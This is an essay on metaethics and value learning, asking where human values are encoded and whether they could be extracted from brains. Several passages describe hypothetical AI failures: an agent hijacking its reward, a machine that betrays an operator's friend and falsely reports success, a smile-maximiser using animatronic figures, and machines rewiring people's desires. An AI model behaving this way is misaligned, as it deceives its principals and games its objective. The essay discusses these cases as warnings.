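# Where Human Values Are Encoded and What It Would Take to Extract Them from Brains

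## What does it mean to ask where human values are stored?

Human values, in the sense that concerns metaethics, are the things people ultimately care about, such as a child's survival or not being lied to by a friend. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. One of its questions is where an investigator would have to look for the information that settles what humans ultimately value, if such information exists. The answer may be "in the brain", as most people first say, but this is less clear than it sounds because "value", "information" and "where" each have more than one meaning.

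The question matters in practice for value learning, which means building a machine that infers what humans value from evidence instead of working from a written list. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, sketches a machine that builds a model of the world, identifies one part of the model as the human operator, applies "explicit rules" to extract the operator's preferences from that part, and rates possible outcomes by those preferences. Whoever writes those rules decides, knowingly or not, which part of the world to read and what counts as a preference. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, reviewed the proposals then available and concluded that none had a satisfactory definition of human values.

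### Ends, means and the numbers attached to them

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person wants because of what it leads to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with someone whose sister has pneumonia. They want to inject her with penicillin and they want her to live, and English uses the verb "want" for both. But if they came to believe that penicillin would kill her, they would no longer want to inject it, though they would still want her to live.

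Yudkowsky makes this exact with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for what the agent prefers. "Sister lives" gets 1 and "sister dies" gets 0. He supposes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's utility times its probability given the act:

EU(inject) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

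EU(do not inject) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

So the agent injects. Exchange the two survival chances and the choice reverses, although no number in the utility function has changed. The terminal value is in the utility function, and the instrumental value of penicillin comes from beliefs about cause and effect. (An outcome here has to be a whole course of events. If saving the sister somehow led a black hole to swallow the Earth, that would be one outcome with its own low number, and a refusal to inject would not show that her life had mattered only as a means.)

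Yudkowsky doubts that people could state their utility functions if a designer asked for them. Someone who wants to ban guns may take a moment to notice that the aim is less crime, and another to notice that less crime matters for the sake of human lives. Yudkowsky thinks people find out their own values only through "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology".

Economists instead build the utility function from choices, following a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They observe which of two options the agent picks and treat the pick as the preference. Sotala objects that this ignores everything inside the agent. He cites a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will receive the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get the tray with two. A utility function fitted to the pointing would record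 a preference for fewer treats, though the children probably wanted more.

A reward function also hands out numbers, but to states or acts as they occur. Engineers train a learning system to maximise the total over time, or a theorist assumes that an animal does so. The important difference lies in what the numbers attach to. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, contrast an agent whose only goal is expected reward, and which may therefore hijack its own reward function, with an agent whose utility function covers states of affairs. Soares has a case that shows why this matters for human preferences. An operator asks a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine can do it, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and spend the savings on the operator's comfort. Judged by what the operator gets to observe, the betrayal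 may come out ahead. Most people who knew the facts would reject it. (Reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, also has a "value function". It is a forecast of the reward obtainable from a given state, and a high forecast does not make the state a terminal value.)

If people cannot report their terminal values, a programmer can hardly write them into a machine. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 that engineers train a recogniser of happy faces, voices and postures, and then build a machine that acts to produce as many of them as possible. Soares explains that the machine would score highest by filling the world with cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard had acknowledged in 2012. Daniel Dewey instead proposed an agent that has to learn which utility function to maximise, an idea that LessWrong's *value learning* entry dates to 2011.

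Fifteen years on, machines that learn from human preferences are common, but few learn values in this stricter sense. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says its field is mostly concerned with performance on specific skills, not with calibration to specific values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the rewards such methods infer are generally not explicitly linked to particular human values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that implementations of value learning are still scarce.

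### Standard, information and cause

Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. Other countries kept copies that held information about this standard, so people could weigh things without going to the vault. The metalworkers who cast the cylinder were among the causes of its mass. Scratching a copy only made it less accurate, but scratching the original would have changed the kilogram itself.

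Someone who asks "Where are human values?" could mean any of three things. They could be asking about the standard of rightness, which is whatever makes one outcome or act better than another. They could be asking about the information an investigator could examine to learn what that standard is. Or they could be asking what caused that information to be where it is.

Evolution is the usual example of a cause that people mistake for a standard. Sotala borrows a formal model of it from Singh and colleagues, in which a fitness function scores an agent's history by its effect on surviving offspring. The agent cannot observe this function and can only pursue the rewards defined by its inner reward function. Selection favours the reward function that yields the highest fitness on average across environments. Such a process would produce creatures that want food and sex without wanting fitness.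 Soares points out that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure for reproduction do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. This is good evidence that people do not treat fitness as their standard. A philosopher could still claim that fitness is the standard, but would need an argument beyond the causal history.

The standard can also be distinct from the information about it. Suppose something outside all minds made acts right or wrong, and human brains had come to track it. Brains would then be useful to consult but capable of error, like the national copies. Alternatively, the standard might be, in Soares's words, "what I would want, if I had more knowledge and time to think". Moving from present wants to these improved ones is called idealisation. No scan would find the result already in the brain, though it might supply much of the information needed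 to work it out.

I doubt that a designer can skip the standard for long and work only with the information, even though the information is what a machine can use. A copy of the kilogram is accurate or inaccurate only in relation to the cylinder. Similarly, a designer needs some view of the standard for values to say that one source of evidence about them is better than another.

### How one thing carries information about another

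The standard measure of information comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. His unit is the bit, the amount that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store. He measures uncertainty by entropy, written *H*. For possibilities with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

An even choice between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has 0. The information that a signal *Y* carries about some matter *X* is the uncertainty about *X* beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains after someone has seen *Y*:

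I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Later writers named this quantity mutual information.

Take a person who prefers either tea or coffee, with each equally likely as far as an investigator knows. An electrode picks up a brain signal with two states, high and low, also equally likely. High goes with tea and low with coffee in 90% of cases. Before the reading, the uncertainty is 1 bit. After a reading of "high", tea has probability 0.9 and coffee 0.1, which leaves

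H(X|Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits

A reading of "low" leaves the same uncertainty, with the probabilities of the two drinks swapped. The signal therefore carries 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits, about the preference.

A signal that is right nine times in ten removes only about half of the uncertainty. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* gives a similar example of a line that transmits 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles 1 in 100. The line carries 919 bits a second, although subtracting the ten errors would give 990, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. That uncertainty removes 0.081 bits per symbol. If the line garbles symbols so badly that what arrives is independent of what was sent, half of them still match by chance, but the line carries no information.

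Base rates can mislead in a similar way. If nine in ten people prefer tea, a broken electrode that always outputs "tea" is right 90% of the time but gives no information about any one person's preference. A report that some brain measure "predicts preferences with 90% accuracy" therefore means little unless we know how often a blind guess would be right.

If the errors in separate readings are independent, enough repeated readings can make the remaining uncertainty arbitrarily small, so noise alone is not a fundamental obstacle.

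### Why correlation is not yet content

Suppose that repetition did raise the electrode's information about the preference to a full bit. A year of the same person's shop receipts might provide as much, and nobody would conclude that the preference for tea is stored in the receipts. The receipts correlate with the preference because it helped to cause the purchases, and the correlation lasts only as long as the circumstances do. If a coffee drinker came to stay for a long time, the receipts would no longer reliably indicate the person's preference, even though it hadn't changed.

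Soares retells an old machine learning parable with the same moral. A program learned to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on pictures held back from its training but failed on new ones. The empty woods had been photographed on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to detect brightness, which was enough to tell the two groups apart in the original set of pictures.

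Shannon's measure cannot detect this kind of mistake, and he did not intend it to. He set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver adds in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can be equal in information. For example, if the electrode's pattern were reversed, so that high went with coffee in 90% of cases, the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits, because it does not depend on which state stands for which drink.

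A shift cipher moves each letter along the alphabet by a number of places, and that number is the key. The textbook *Cryptography* proves that if all 26 keys are equally likely, seeing an enciphered letter doesn't change the probability of any possible original letter. This property is called perfect secrecy, and Juergensen and Robbins, in *Towards Foundations of Cryptography*, credit the idea to Shannon. An interceptor who sees only the enciphered text learns nothing about the message, but someone who also has the key can recover all of it.

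A person's preference between tea and coffee can be recorded by writing 0 for tea or 1 for coffee, tossing a coin, and swapping the digit if the coin lands heads. The written digit alone carries zero bits about the preference, as does the result of the toss, but together they carry one bit. The question of which of the two holds the preference therefore has no good answer.

Brain recordings may be like the written digit. The comparison is imperfect because nobody encrypted the brain, and investigators can observe how its signals drive speech and movement. But nobody can read a person's values from a recording without a rule for interpreting it. Soares's "explicit rules" would have to serve as the key, and philosophers dispute whether the physical facts about a brain determine one key or fit several incompatible ones, which is known as underdetermination.

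Content also differs from correlation in that it is about something. Yudkowsky considers the claim that a mother who helps her son wants only to believe that he is well. If that were so, she would be indifferent between any two futures that left her in the same state of mind, and she would be unlikely to die pushing him out of the path of a truck. She values her living son rather than the thought of him in her head. A brain could therefore contain all the information about its owner's values even if those values were almost entirely about things outside it.

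The information that determines what humans ultimately value could be in three places. It might be in physical structures outside minds, in which case someone could in principle learn what is right without examining what anybody wants. It might be in brains as they are now, in the states that make people want what they want. Or it might be in something defined in terms of brains but not identical to any present brain state, such as what a person would want if fully informed.

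## Could the standard of right and wrong be written into the physical world outside minds?

A standard of rightness outside minds would be like the metal cylinder near Paris that once defined the kilogram. An investigator with good enough instruments could read it and use it to correct human opinions, without finding out what anybody wants. Yudkowsky argued against such a standard in two essays, one about what kind of thing rightness is and the other about how someone with no moral information could look for it.

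### No atom of justice

In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky thinks that someone who judges an act to be wrong is applying a logical function to physical facts, and that the function has no location. He quotes a scene from Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather* in which Death, who thinks justice is a lie that people need to believe, challenges a woman to grind the universe to powder, sieve it and show him one atom of justice. Yudkowsky agrees that she would find none but denies that this makes justice a lie. He compares moral judgment to multiplication. If a heap of two apples and a heap of three lie on a table, their product is 6, even though nobody would find a 6 by grinding up the table.

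Yudkowsky's example of such a function is fairness. Three people find a pie at the same moment on unclaimed land. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks a fair division would take equal account of everyone's ideas about fairness. He sides with Yancy. Nobody has worked harder for the pie than the others, so fairness reduces to a function that divides it equally by the number of people. For three people the function gives a third each, whether or not anyone carries out the division. Defining fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair would be circular, because nobody could say what those thoughts were about.

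To show that rightness must be logical and not physical, Yudkowsky adapts the Euthyphro dilemma, which goes back to a dialogue by Plato. The original question is whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Later writers asked the same about God and goodness. If God's command makes an act good, then a command to slaughter babies would make that good, which few people accept. If God commands the act because it is already good, then its goodness comes from somewhere else. Yudkowsky replaces God with a great stone tablet that has the moral law carved on it:

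1. If the tablet made acts right or wrong, recarving it would change which acts were right.
2. No recarving could make it right to slaughter babies.
3. So the tablet does not make acts right or wrong, and neither does any other physical thing that someone could alter.
4. If a claim stays true however anyone rearranges the physical world, it is a logical truth.
5. So what is right is a logical matter.

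The second step is itself a moral judgement, though few readers will dispute it. It concerns the basic rule, not every verdict that follows from it. Physical changes can still affect whether a particular act is right. For example, changing the liquid in a syringe can turn a medical injection into murder.

The fourth step is weaker. Chemists discovered by experiment that water is H₂O, and many philosophers hold that nothing could have been water without being H₂O. If they are right, a truth may be about matter even if no rearrangement of matter could change it. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works against the idea that a tablet could make something right merely by having it written there, but it does not rule out that goodness is some natural property, as water is H₂O.

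If a tablet can't be the standard of right and wrong because someone could alter it, then neither can the present state of anyone's brain, which someone could also alter. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Is Morality Given?* (2008), the character Obert says that a pill could make him prefer murder, but that murder would still be wrong.

### What picks out the function

The two heaps of apples have a product of 6 but also a sum of 5, and nothing on the table determines whether to multiply or add. Similarly, if rightness is a logical function, countless other functions would rank acts differently. Something has to pick out the one that people mean, and the comparison with apples doesn't explain what does.

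Yudkowsky imagines an agent, Clippy, that cares only about the number of paperclips in existence. In his view, Clippy isn't mistaken about what is right, because it computes something other than rightness. When people ask whether life is *really* better than paperclips, "better" refers to the function humans compute, which ranks life higher. He concludes that moral judgement is logic "all the way down".

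The philosopher Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agrees with Yudkowsky about the pie and the missing tablet but rejects this last claim. He argues that logic needs axioms, and that neither logic nor physics supplies the axiom that life and consciousness matter more than paperclips. He thinks biology supplies it. Like Aristotle, he holds that morality makes sense for beings of a certain kind with certain needs, and humans are social animals with those needs.

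A reader replied under Pigliucci's post that Yudkowsky could accept all this, since human biology would explain why humans care about one logical function and not another. Pigliucci answered that Yudkowsky would then have to give up "all the way down". Pigliucci has the stronger argument about where the information is. Logic may determine what a function outputs, but an investigator can't learn from logic which function humans use the word "right" for. If he means that biology makes the axioms correct, however, his argument doesn't support that, because evolution may have caused people to hold an axiom without making it true.

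Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, doubts that there is a definite function to find. In a consistent mathematical system, a verified proof rules out any proof of the opposite. Dai points out in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012) that moral arguments offer no such guarantee. People often overturn one moral argument with another, and they may reach different conclusions if they hear the arguments in a different order or mood. For all anyone knows, a person who thinks hard about fairness is moving at random from one conclusion to the next.

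Pigliucci objects that logic also covers inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects proof, and that people dispute evolution and climate change without casting doubt on either. Both points are fair, but they don't answer Dai's worry about order, because a biologist who reads the evidence for evolution in reverse order should still end up believing in evolution.

In the comments on *Morality Isn't Logical*, Yudkowsky explains that by "logical" he means narrowing down abstract models rather than pointing to part of the physical universe. He grants that he has no exact description of morality and that his own moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes his readers share. Another commenter compares present-day moralists to the Pythagoreans, who argued over whether irrational numbers exist. Their confusion did not prevent later mathematicians from making the idea of number precise.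 Dai replies that decision theorists can let simplicity guide their search because the correct decision theory is probably fairly simple, but human values may well be complex. If he is right, one brain might lead to several incompatible standards, depending on which arguments the person encountered first.

### Looking for morality with no information

Yudkowsky once held the view he attacks. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he recalls believing in 1999 that he knew nothing about morality, because his intuitions came from evolution, which he saw no reason to trust. He thought morality might require the extermination of humanity, and that if it did, humanity should be exterminated. He expected a superintelligent machine with no values of its own to work out what morality required, simply because it would be superintelligent.

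He now thinks such a machine could not even begin. He relies on the no-free-lunch theorems of computer science, which he states as the premise that no plan is better on average than any other in a universe of maximum entropy, where nothing is more likely than anything else. Someone who knows nothing about morality likewise has no reason to expect one procedure to find it sooner than another. They also cannot write a program to find the right procedure, because the same problem arises for that program.

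Suppose there are 20 kinds of act and that morality marks each of them as right or wrong. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible moralities. If all of them are equally likely, each act has an even chance of being right. Learning 19 of the verdicts would leave two possible moralities that disagree about the twentieth act, so its chance of being right would still be one half. A machine, however intelligent, could not predict the last verdict better than chance unless it had some initial reason to think certain moralities more likely than others, such as a hunch that suffering counts against an act.

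A commenter on *Could Anything Be Right?* objects that Yudkowsky has misstated the theorems. The commenter says that they average over all utility functions, and that a theorem about a maximum-entropy universe would be useless because people know the universe is not like that. The correction helps Yudkowsky's argument, because regularities in nature help a machine predict an act's results but do not determine which utility function it should use to judge those results.

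Recognising morality would be as hard as searching for it. If the machine found a tablet that said "Thou shalt murder" and gave no justification, Yudkowsky asks, what would make this morality and not just a carved stone? He borrows the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that someone who believes beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds does not have false beliefs about beavers, because those beliefs are not about beavers. A person has to get some things right about a subject before they can be wrong about the rest. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who asks what is right must already have a starting point in their brain, even if they can't put it into words. It would include the ways they respond to moral arguments, and perhaps a preference for joy over sorrow. People who reject everything evolution gave them would also have to reject their intuition that evolution is a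 poor moral guide.

Another commenter replies that Yudkowsky conflates whether anyone can know what morality requires with whether its content is arbitrary. The commenter argues that the murder tablet is troubling because it seems arbitrary, but that intuitions from human DNA are arbitrary in the same way, since people find them in themselves and do not choose them. The commenter adds that a morality could exist that nobody was able to know.

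This objection defeats the reading of the essay as proof that no standard exists outside minds, because a cipher may contain a message even if nobody has the key. It does not refute the more modest claim that a search has to start with information the searcher already has. That claim is consistent with any account of how the information got into the brain, including one in which some outside standard put it there.

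### What moral realists claim

Moral realists think such a standard exists. They hold that some evaluative truths do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes, meaning their desires, approval and judgements about what there is reason to do. Russ Shafer-Landau calls this stance-independence. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) illustrates it with the claim that Hitler was morally depraved. The claim depends on Hitler's own attitudes, since it would have been false if he had valued peace and human rights. But given what he did value, realists hold that he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thinks.

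Shafer-Landau and David Enoch are non-naturalists, who think that evaluative facts cannot be reduced to natural facts. In Street's account of the position, evaluative facts also play no part in causal explanations. A non-naturalist can therefore agree with Death, in Terry Pratchett's *Hogfather*, that sieving the universe would not turn up an atom of justice. One motive for the view is G. E. Moore's point that however fully someone describes an act in natural terms, it still seems sensible to ask whether the act is good. Enoch adds an argument from deliberation. A person who agonises over whether to leave a sick parent for a job abroad is trying to get the answer right, and would miss the point by merely predicting what they were going to want. People cannot avoid deliberating, and Enoch thinks this entitles them to believe in the truths they are looking for when they deliberate, much as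 physicists are entitled to believe in the particles their explanations need. A critic can answer that deliberation may require only the assumption that there is an answer. If non-naturalists are right, the standard is outside both minds and the physical world, and no instrument could detect it directly.

Naturalists such as Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon place moral properties in the world that science studies. They compare goodness with water, which people recognized for thousands of years before anyone discovered that it was H₂O. Sturgeon argues that moral facts explain events. For example, Hitler did what he did partly because he was depraved. Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to support one another, much as health is a cluster of bodily conditions. Investigators could study such a property by ordinary scientific methods, and much of it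 would lie outside anyone's mind.

This is the most promising form of the idea that the standard is in the physical world, but the investigator still has to find out *which* natural property goodness is. Street quotes Sturgeon's view that the answer will have to come from "our best moral theory" together with the best theory of everything else. Moral theorists begin with judgements that people already make, so even a naturalist who believes goodness is out in the world must consult minds to identify it.

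Some philosophers argue that goodness is independent of our attitudes in a weaker sense: our actual attitudes fix which natural property the word "good" names, but that property would still be good if our attitudes changed. Street replies that creatures with other attitudes could fix the meaning of their own word in the same way. If the two groups argued about what was good, they would be talking past each other and neither would be mistaken, so she does not count the view as realism. By her test Yudkowsky is not a realist, since he thinks that humans and Clippy compute different functions and that neither is in error about the other's. He denies that his view is anti-realism.

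### Evolution and independent moral truth

If an independent standard exists, something must connect it with the moral opinions in human brains, or those opinions are no guide to it. One commenter on *Is Morality Given?* thinks that nothing does. Evolution, game theory and the spread of ideas explain why murder seems wrong, and once these causes are known, the feeling gives no further information about any independent standard. In Shannon's notation, let *S* be the standard, *B* the brain's evaluations and *C* their causes. If *B* adds nothing about *S* to what *C* already provides, then

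I(S;B) ≤ I(S;C)

The commenter concludes that moral feelings cannot inform anyone about *S*, but that follows only if *C* carries no information about *S* either. Street's dilemma is about whether *C* carries such information.

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Across cultures, people tend to judge that they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, and that they ought to repay a kindness. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that help received calls for help in return. Street thinks selection influenced values indirectly, by shaping simple, heritable inclinations that later shaped the judgements people make in words. If humans had evolved as lions did, with males inclined to kill offspring that were not their own, human ethics would presumably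 be very different. She warns that this account is speculative and that her argument depends on it being roughly true.

A realist has to say whether selection's influence on our value judgements is related to the independent moral truths. If it is not, our judgements could match those truths only by luck, and most of them would probably be false. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist may answer that humans have corrected their judgements by rational reflection. But when people reflect, they can only test some value judgements against others, and selection has influenced all of them.

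A realist could instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, the "adaptive link account". On the adaptive link account, judging that they should care for their young led creatures to do so, and more of their young survived, whether or not the judgement was true. Animals gained from noticing fires and predators, but it is much harder to see what they would have gained from noticing a moral truth that has no effects. The simpler hypothesis also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders. Many people now reject that tendency, so a realist can hardly say that it evolved because it was correct.

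Naturalists have a better answer than non-naturalists here, because they can say that moral facts are natural facts and that animals evolved to detect many of those. Street replies that the problem remains, because even if our ancestors could detect some natural property, their survival did not depend on knowing that this property, and not another, was goodness.

Realists have also suggested that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability, as the capacity to do astrophysics is. Street finds it hard to believe that such a specialised ability, which she compares to the human eye, could arise by accident. This seems to be the weakest part of her case, because astrophysicists rely on general reasoning, and a realist could say the same of ethics. The realist would still need to explain how general reasoning gets its first correct moral premise, which is the problem Yudkowsky's imagined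 machine could not solve.

Some philosophers reject the dilemma itself. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed. *Darwin and moral realism*, by Knut Olav Skarsaune, argues that realists can cope with the dilemma whether a given normative claim is true or false. An example is the claim that pain is bad. If it is true, then selection gave people a true belief when it made them averse to pain, even though it did so only because creatures with that aversion left more descendants. People can build other moral knowledge on that belief. If the claim is false, selection has given everyone a false belief about something very basic. Scepticism is then the correct conclusion, and it can't count as an objection to realism. Skarsaune concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts about moral knowledge that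 realists already faced.

His reply shows that someone who is already confident of a few value judgements can remain a realist. It is less useful to someone who wants a reason to trust those judgements. A realist may compare them to eyesight, which nobody can defend without using their eyes. But the cases differ if Street is right, because the best explanation of why people see trees includes trees, while the best explanation of why people value their children does not include any independent fact that children are valuable.

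Street concludes that nothing was valuable until living things began to value things, and that evaluative truths depend on the attitudes that resulted. On her view, people can still be wrong, because a judgement may fail when they test it against their other judgements.

### Value as part of experience

Pain looks like the best case for a realist, because its badness does not seem to be a matter of opinion. The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce holds that goodness and badness are properties of felt experience. *By Which It May Be Judged* quotes an unnamed early transhumanist who likewise says the badness of agony is "built into the nature of the experience itself", and adds, "Only a zombie wouldn't value Heaven over Hell." (In philosophy, a zombie behaves like a person but has no experiences.) In its best form, the view avoids much of the puzzle about how people detect value. Someone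 in agony does not have to infer that it is bad, and it is easy to see why animals evolved to notice their own pain.

Street answers with a second dilemma, about whether the definition of pain should include an immediate inclination to avoid or stop the sensation. The sensation can occur without that inclination, since some patients report after surgery or certain drugs that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. If pain is only the sensation, a realist has to insist that this patient still has a reason to get rid of it, which is hard to believe. If pain includes the inclination, then its badness depends on an evaluative attitude.

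A defender of the experience view could accept the second result without giving up much. The attitude in question is the suffering creature's immediate reaction rather than a considered opinion, and a torturer's approval does not cancel it. The defender would have to drop the claim that the badness of suffering is independent of anyone's valuing.

The view does not support a standard outside minds, because experiences occur in minds. An investigator who accepted it would still need to study brains, but would look for what creatures feel rather than what they want, and would have to include animals that never form a moral judgement.

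### Whether physics can define a final goal

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) asks what goal someone could give a superintelligent machine meant to protect humanity, if the goal had to remain well defined however much the machine learned. His example is a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It might begin by encouraging compassion and churchgoing. If it then discovered that there are no souls, its goal would be meaningless. Tegmark suspects that "the meaningfulness of human life" could turn out the same way.

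A goal stated in purely physical terms would avoid this risk. Tegmark says that, leaving quantum effects aside, a fully well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But physics may not provide a definite end of time, and an arrangement the machine reached earlier would probably not last. A function that scored every arrangement would have to cover more than a googolplex of them (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Most of those arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, and human experience gives no guidance on how good they are.

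Tegmark considers several physical quantities that are probably definable and that a machine could maximise. One is entropy, which increases in closed systems anyway and leads (if gravity is ignored) to a uniform universe where nothing changes. Others are the share of all matter that takes the form of humans or of *E. coli* bacteria, a measure of future opportunities called causal entropy, the machine's own ability to predict the future, and the computing capacity of the universe. He takes the amount of consciousness most seriously, because on most definitions of meaning, a universe without consciousness would have none. But maximising consciousness might mean choosing 10 billion people in unbearable suffering over 9 billion happy ones. Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal that is both definable and desirable. Humans are a historical accident and not the best solution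 to any well-defined physics problem, so a machine pursuing such a goal could probably achieve it better by eliminating them.

A list of failed candidates doesn't prove that no candidate could succeed. Tegmark rejects each one because people would hate the result, so he is using human preferences as his test. Someone who believed in a physical standard, as the young Yudkowsky might have done, could reply that people are wrong to hate it. But they would need a reason to think that maximising entropy was right and not merely possible, and physics does not provide one. Tegmark's argument also doesn't rule out a goal that refers to what human brains value. Such a goal would be physical, because brains are arrangements of particles, although nobody could write it as a short formula.

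*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) has a similar gap. It treats AI safety as largely a problem of physics and seeks mathematical bounds on quantities such as irreversible information flow. Its central claim is that systems that violate the conditions for sustained intelligence cannot remain stable or beneficial, whatever their goals. Those conditions may constrain which systems last, but a cruel regime can be stable, so a condition for lasting is not a standard of right and wrong.

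The arguments show at most that the information we can use about right and wrong is in minds. Non-naturalists have no instrument that detects their moral facts, and naturalists rely on existing judgements to decide which natural property is goodness. What makes the information true is still an open question. It could be a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks and that brains have somehow come to reflect, a logical function that brains pick out, as Yudkowsky proposes in *The Meaning of Right*, or the attitudes themselves, as Street believes.

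## Is what is right simply what brains now favour?

If attitudes make moral claims true, the simplest theory is that an act is right when people's brains, in their present state, favour it. An investigator could then read off the standard from a complete scan. But suppose someone puts a drug in the world's water tonight, and by morning everybody wants to murder and approves of it. The theory implies that murder would become right overnight. Few people who consider the case beforehand accept that. Most would say that the drug had made people worse, and would try to stop whoever was about to release it.

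The simple theory also makes it far too easy to improve the world. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a powerful machine with the goal "Do what I want". It scores a future by how much of a thing exists and how strongly the programmer wants it. If the programmer weakly wants something scarce, 20 units of it score 20, whereas 30 units of something the programmer had been made to want strongly would score 60. The machine therefore does better by making the programmer crave something durable and easy to obtain, such as iron atoms, and then supplying plenty of it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes a similar machine, which maximises satisfied desires by rewiring people to be perfectly content lying on the ground. This takes fewer resources than a utopia and removes conflict, because people who want only to lie down don't interfere with each other.

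A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that people do make their own desires easier to satisfy. Some study ascetic philosophies, and many would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another commenter replies that these people change only their instrumental values. That seems right about the juice, though an ascetic may hope to stop wanting pleasure altogether. But unlike the machine, even the ascetic judges the change by values held before it.

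### Fixing the reference

Yudkowsky's own repair, in *The Meaning of Right* (2008), is to tie the word "right" to one particular computation. Let R(*a*, *b*) be the verdict on act *a* that brain state *b* produces. The simple theory takes *b* to be whatever state people are in at the time. If the drug changes that state from *b*₀ to *b*₁, then R(murder, *b*₁) comes out as "right". Yudkowsky instead holds the brain state fixed:

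R₀(*a*) = R(*a*, *b*₀)

R₀ takes only the act as input. It returns "wrong" for murder both before and after the drug, because no later change to anyone's brain can alter *b*₀. People may go on to commit murder, but on this account something other than morality controls what they do.

The kilogram could have had the same protection. If the standard had been the mass of the cylinder near Paris on a certain day in 1889, a later scratch would only have made the cylinder inaccurate.

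*Morality as Fixed Computation* compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first computes 2 + 3, while the second computes whatever it displays itself when those keys are pressed. The first can malfunction and give a wrong answer, but any number the second displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first calculator, except that they can't print out the sum they are working on.

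Fixing the reference raises the problem of which day to choose. Tom McCabe, a commenter on the same essay, asks whether someone born in 1800 and brought to the present by time travel should refuse to listen to arguments against slavery. If *b*₀ were simply a slave-owner's brain in 1800, slavery would always be right in his sense of the word. Yudkowsky avoids this by including in the function the moral arguments that would sway a person who heard them. People's present values then approximate the values they would reach after hearing all the arguments, to the extent that there is a definite result.

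This brings the fixed computation close to idealisation. The philosopher Toby Ord had summarised Yudkowsky's view as "'I should X' means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed", and Yudkowsky wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* to reject that summary. In the comments, Ord imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments, after which no others would change her. He asked whether the question that defines "should" for Mary is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that her starting point includes both her present aim and her responsiveness to the arguments, and that "should" refers to what the starting point develops into. For Mary that may well be everyone's pleasure, as Ord's summary implied.

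The remaining difference is about which changes count. Yudkowsky holds that a change counts only if Mary's starting point licenses it. He accepts changes that come from learning a fact but not from swallowing a drug, and he admits that this distinction is itself a moral judgement. Ord also asked about a case where Mary today would approve of Mary next year, who would approve of Mary in ten years, but Mary today would be appalled by Mary in ten years. Yudkowsky called that progress, and said the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilisation. He may be right about the Greeks, but people could also slide slowly into cruelty while approving of each step.

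### What the idealising theories add to the brain

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the other repair to John Stuart Mill, who thought one pleasure is better than another if people fully acquainted with both prefer it. Henry Sidgwick later identified a person's good with what they would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Twentieth-century philosophers developed this idea into several theories, which differ in how much they take from actual brains.

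Roderick Firth's 1952 theory takes the least from brains. He proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly at once. It has no stake in the outcome and no feelings for or against particular people, and its reactions are consistent. In other respects it is a normal human being. Firth excluded moral knowledge because an observer who already knew what was right would make the definition circular. A brain scan could supply only the "normal human being", meaning the general human tendency to approve of some things and not others, because the definition already specifies the observer's knowledge and impartiality.

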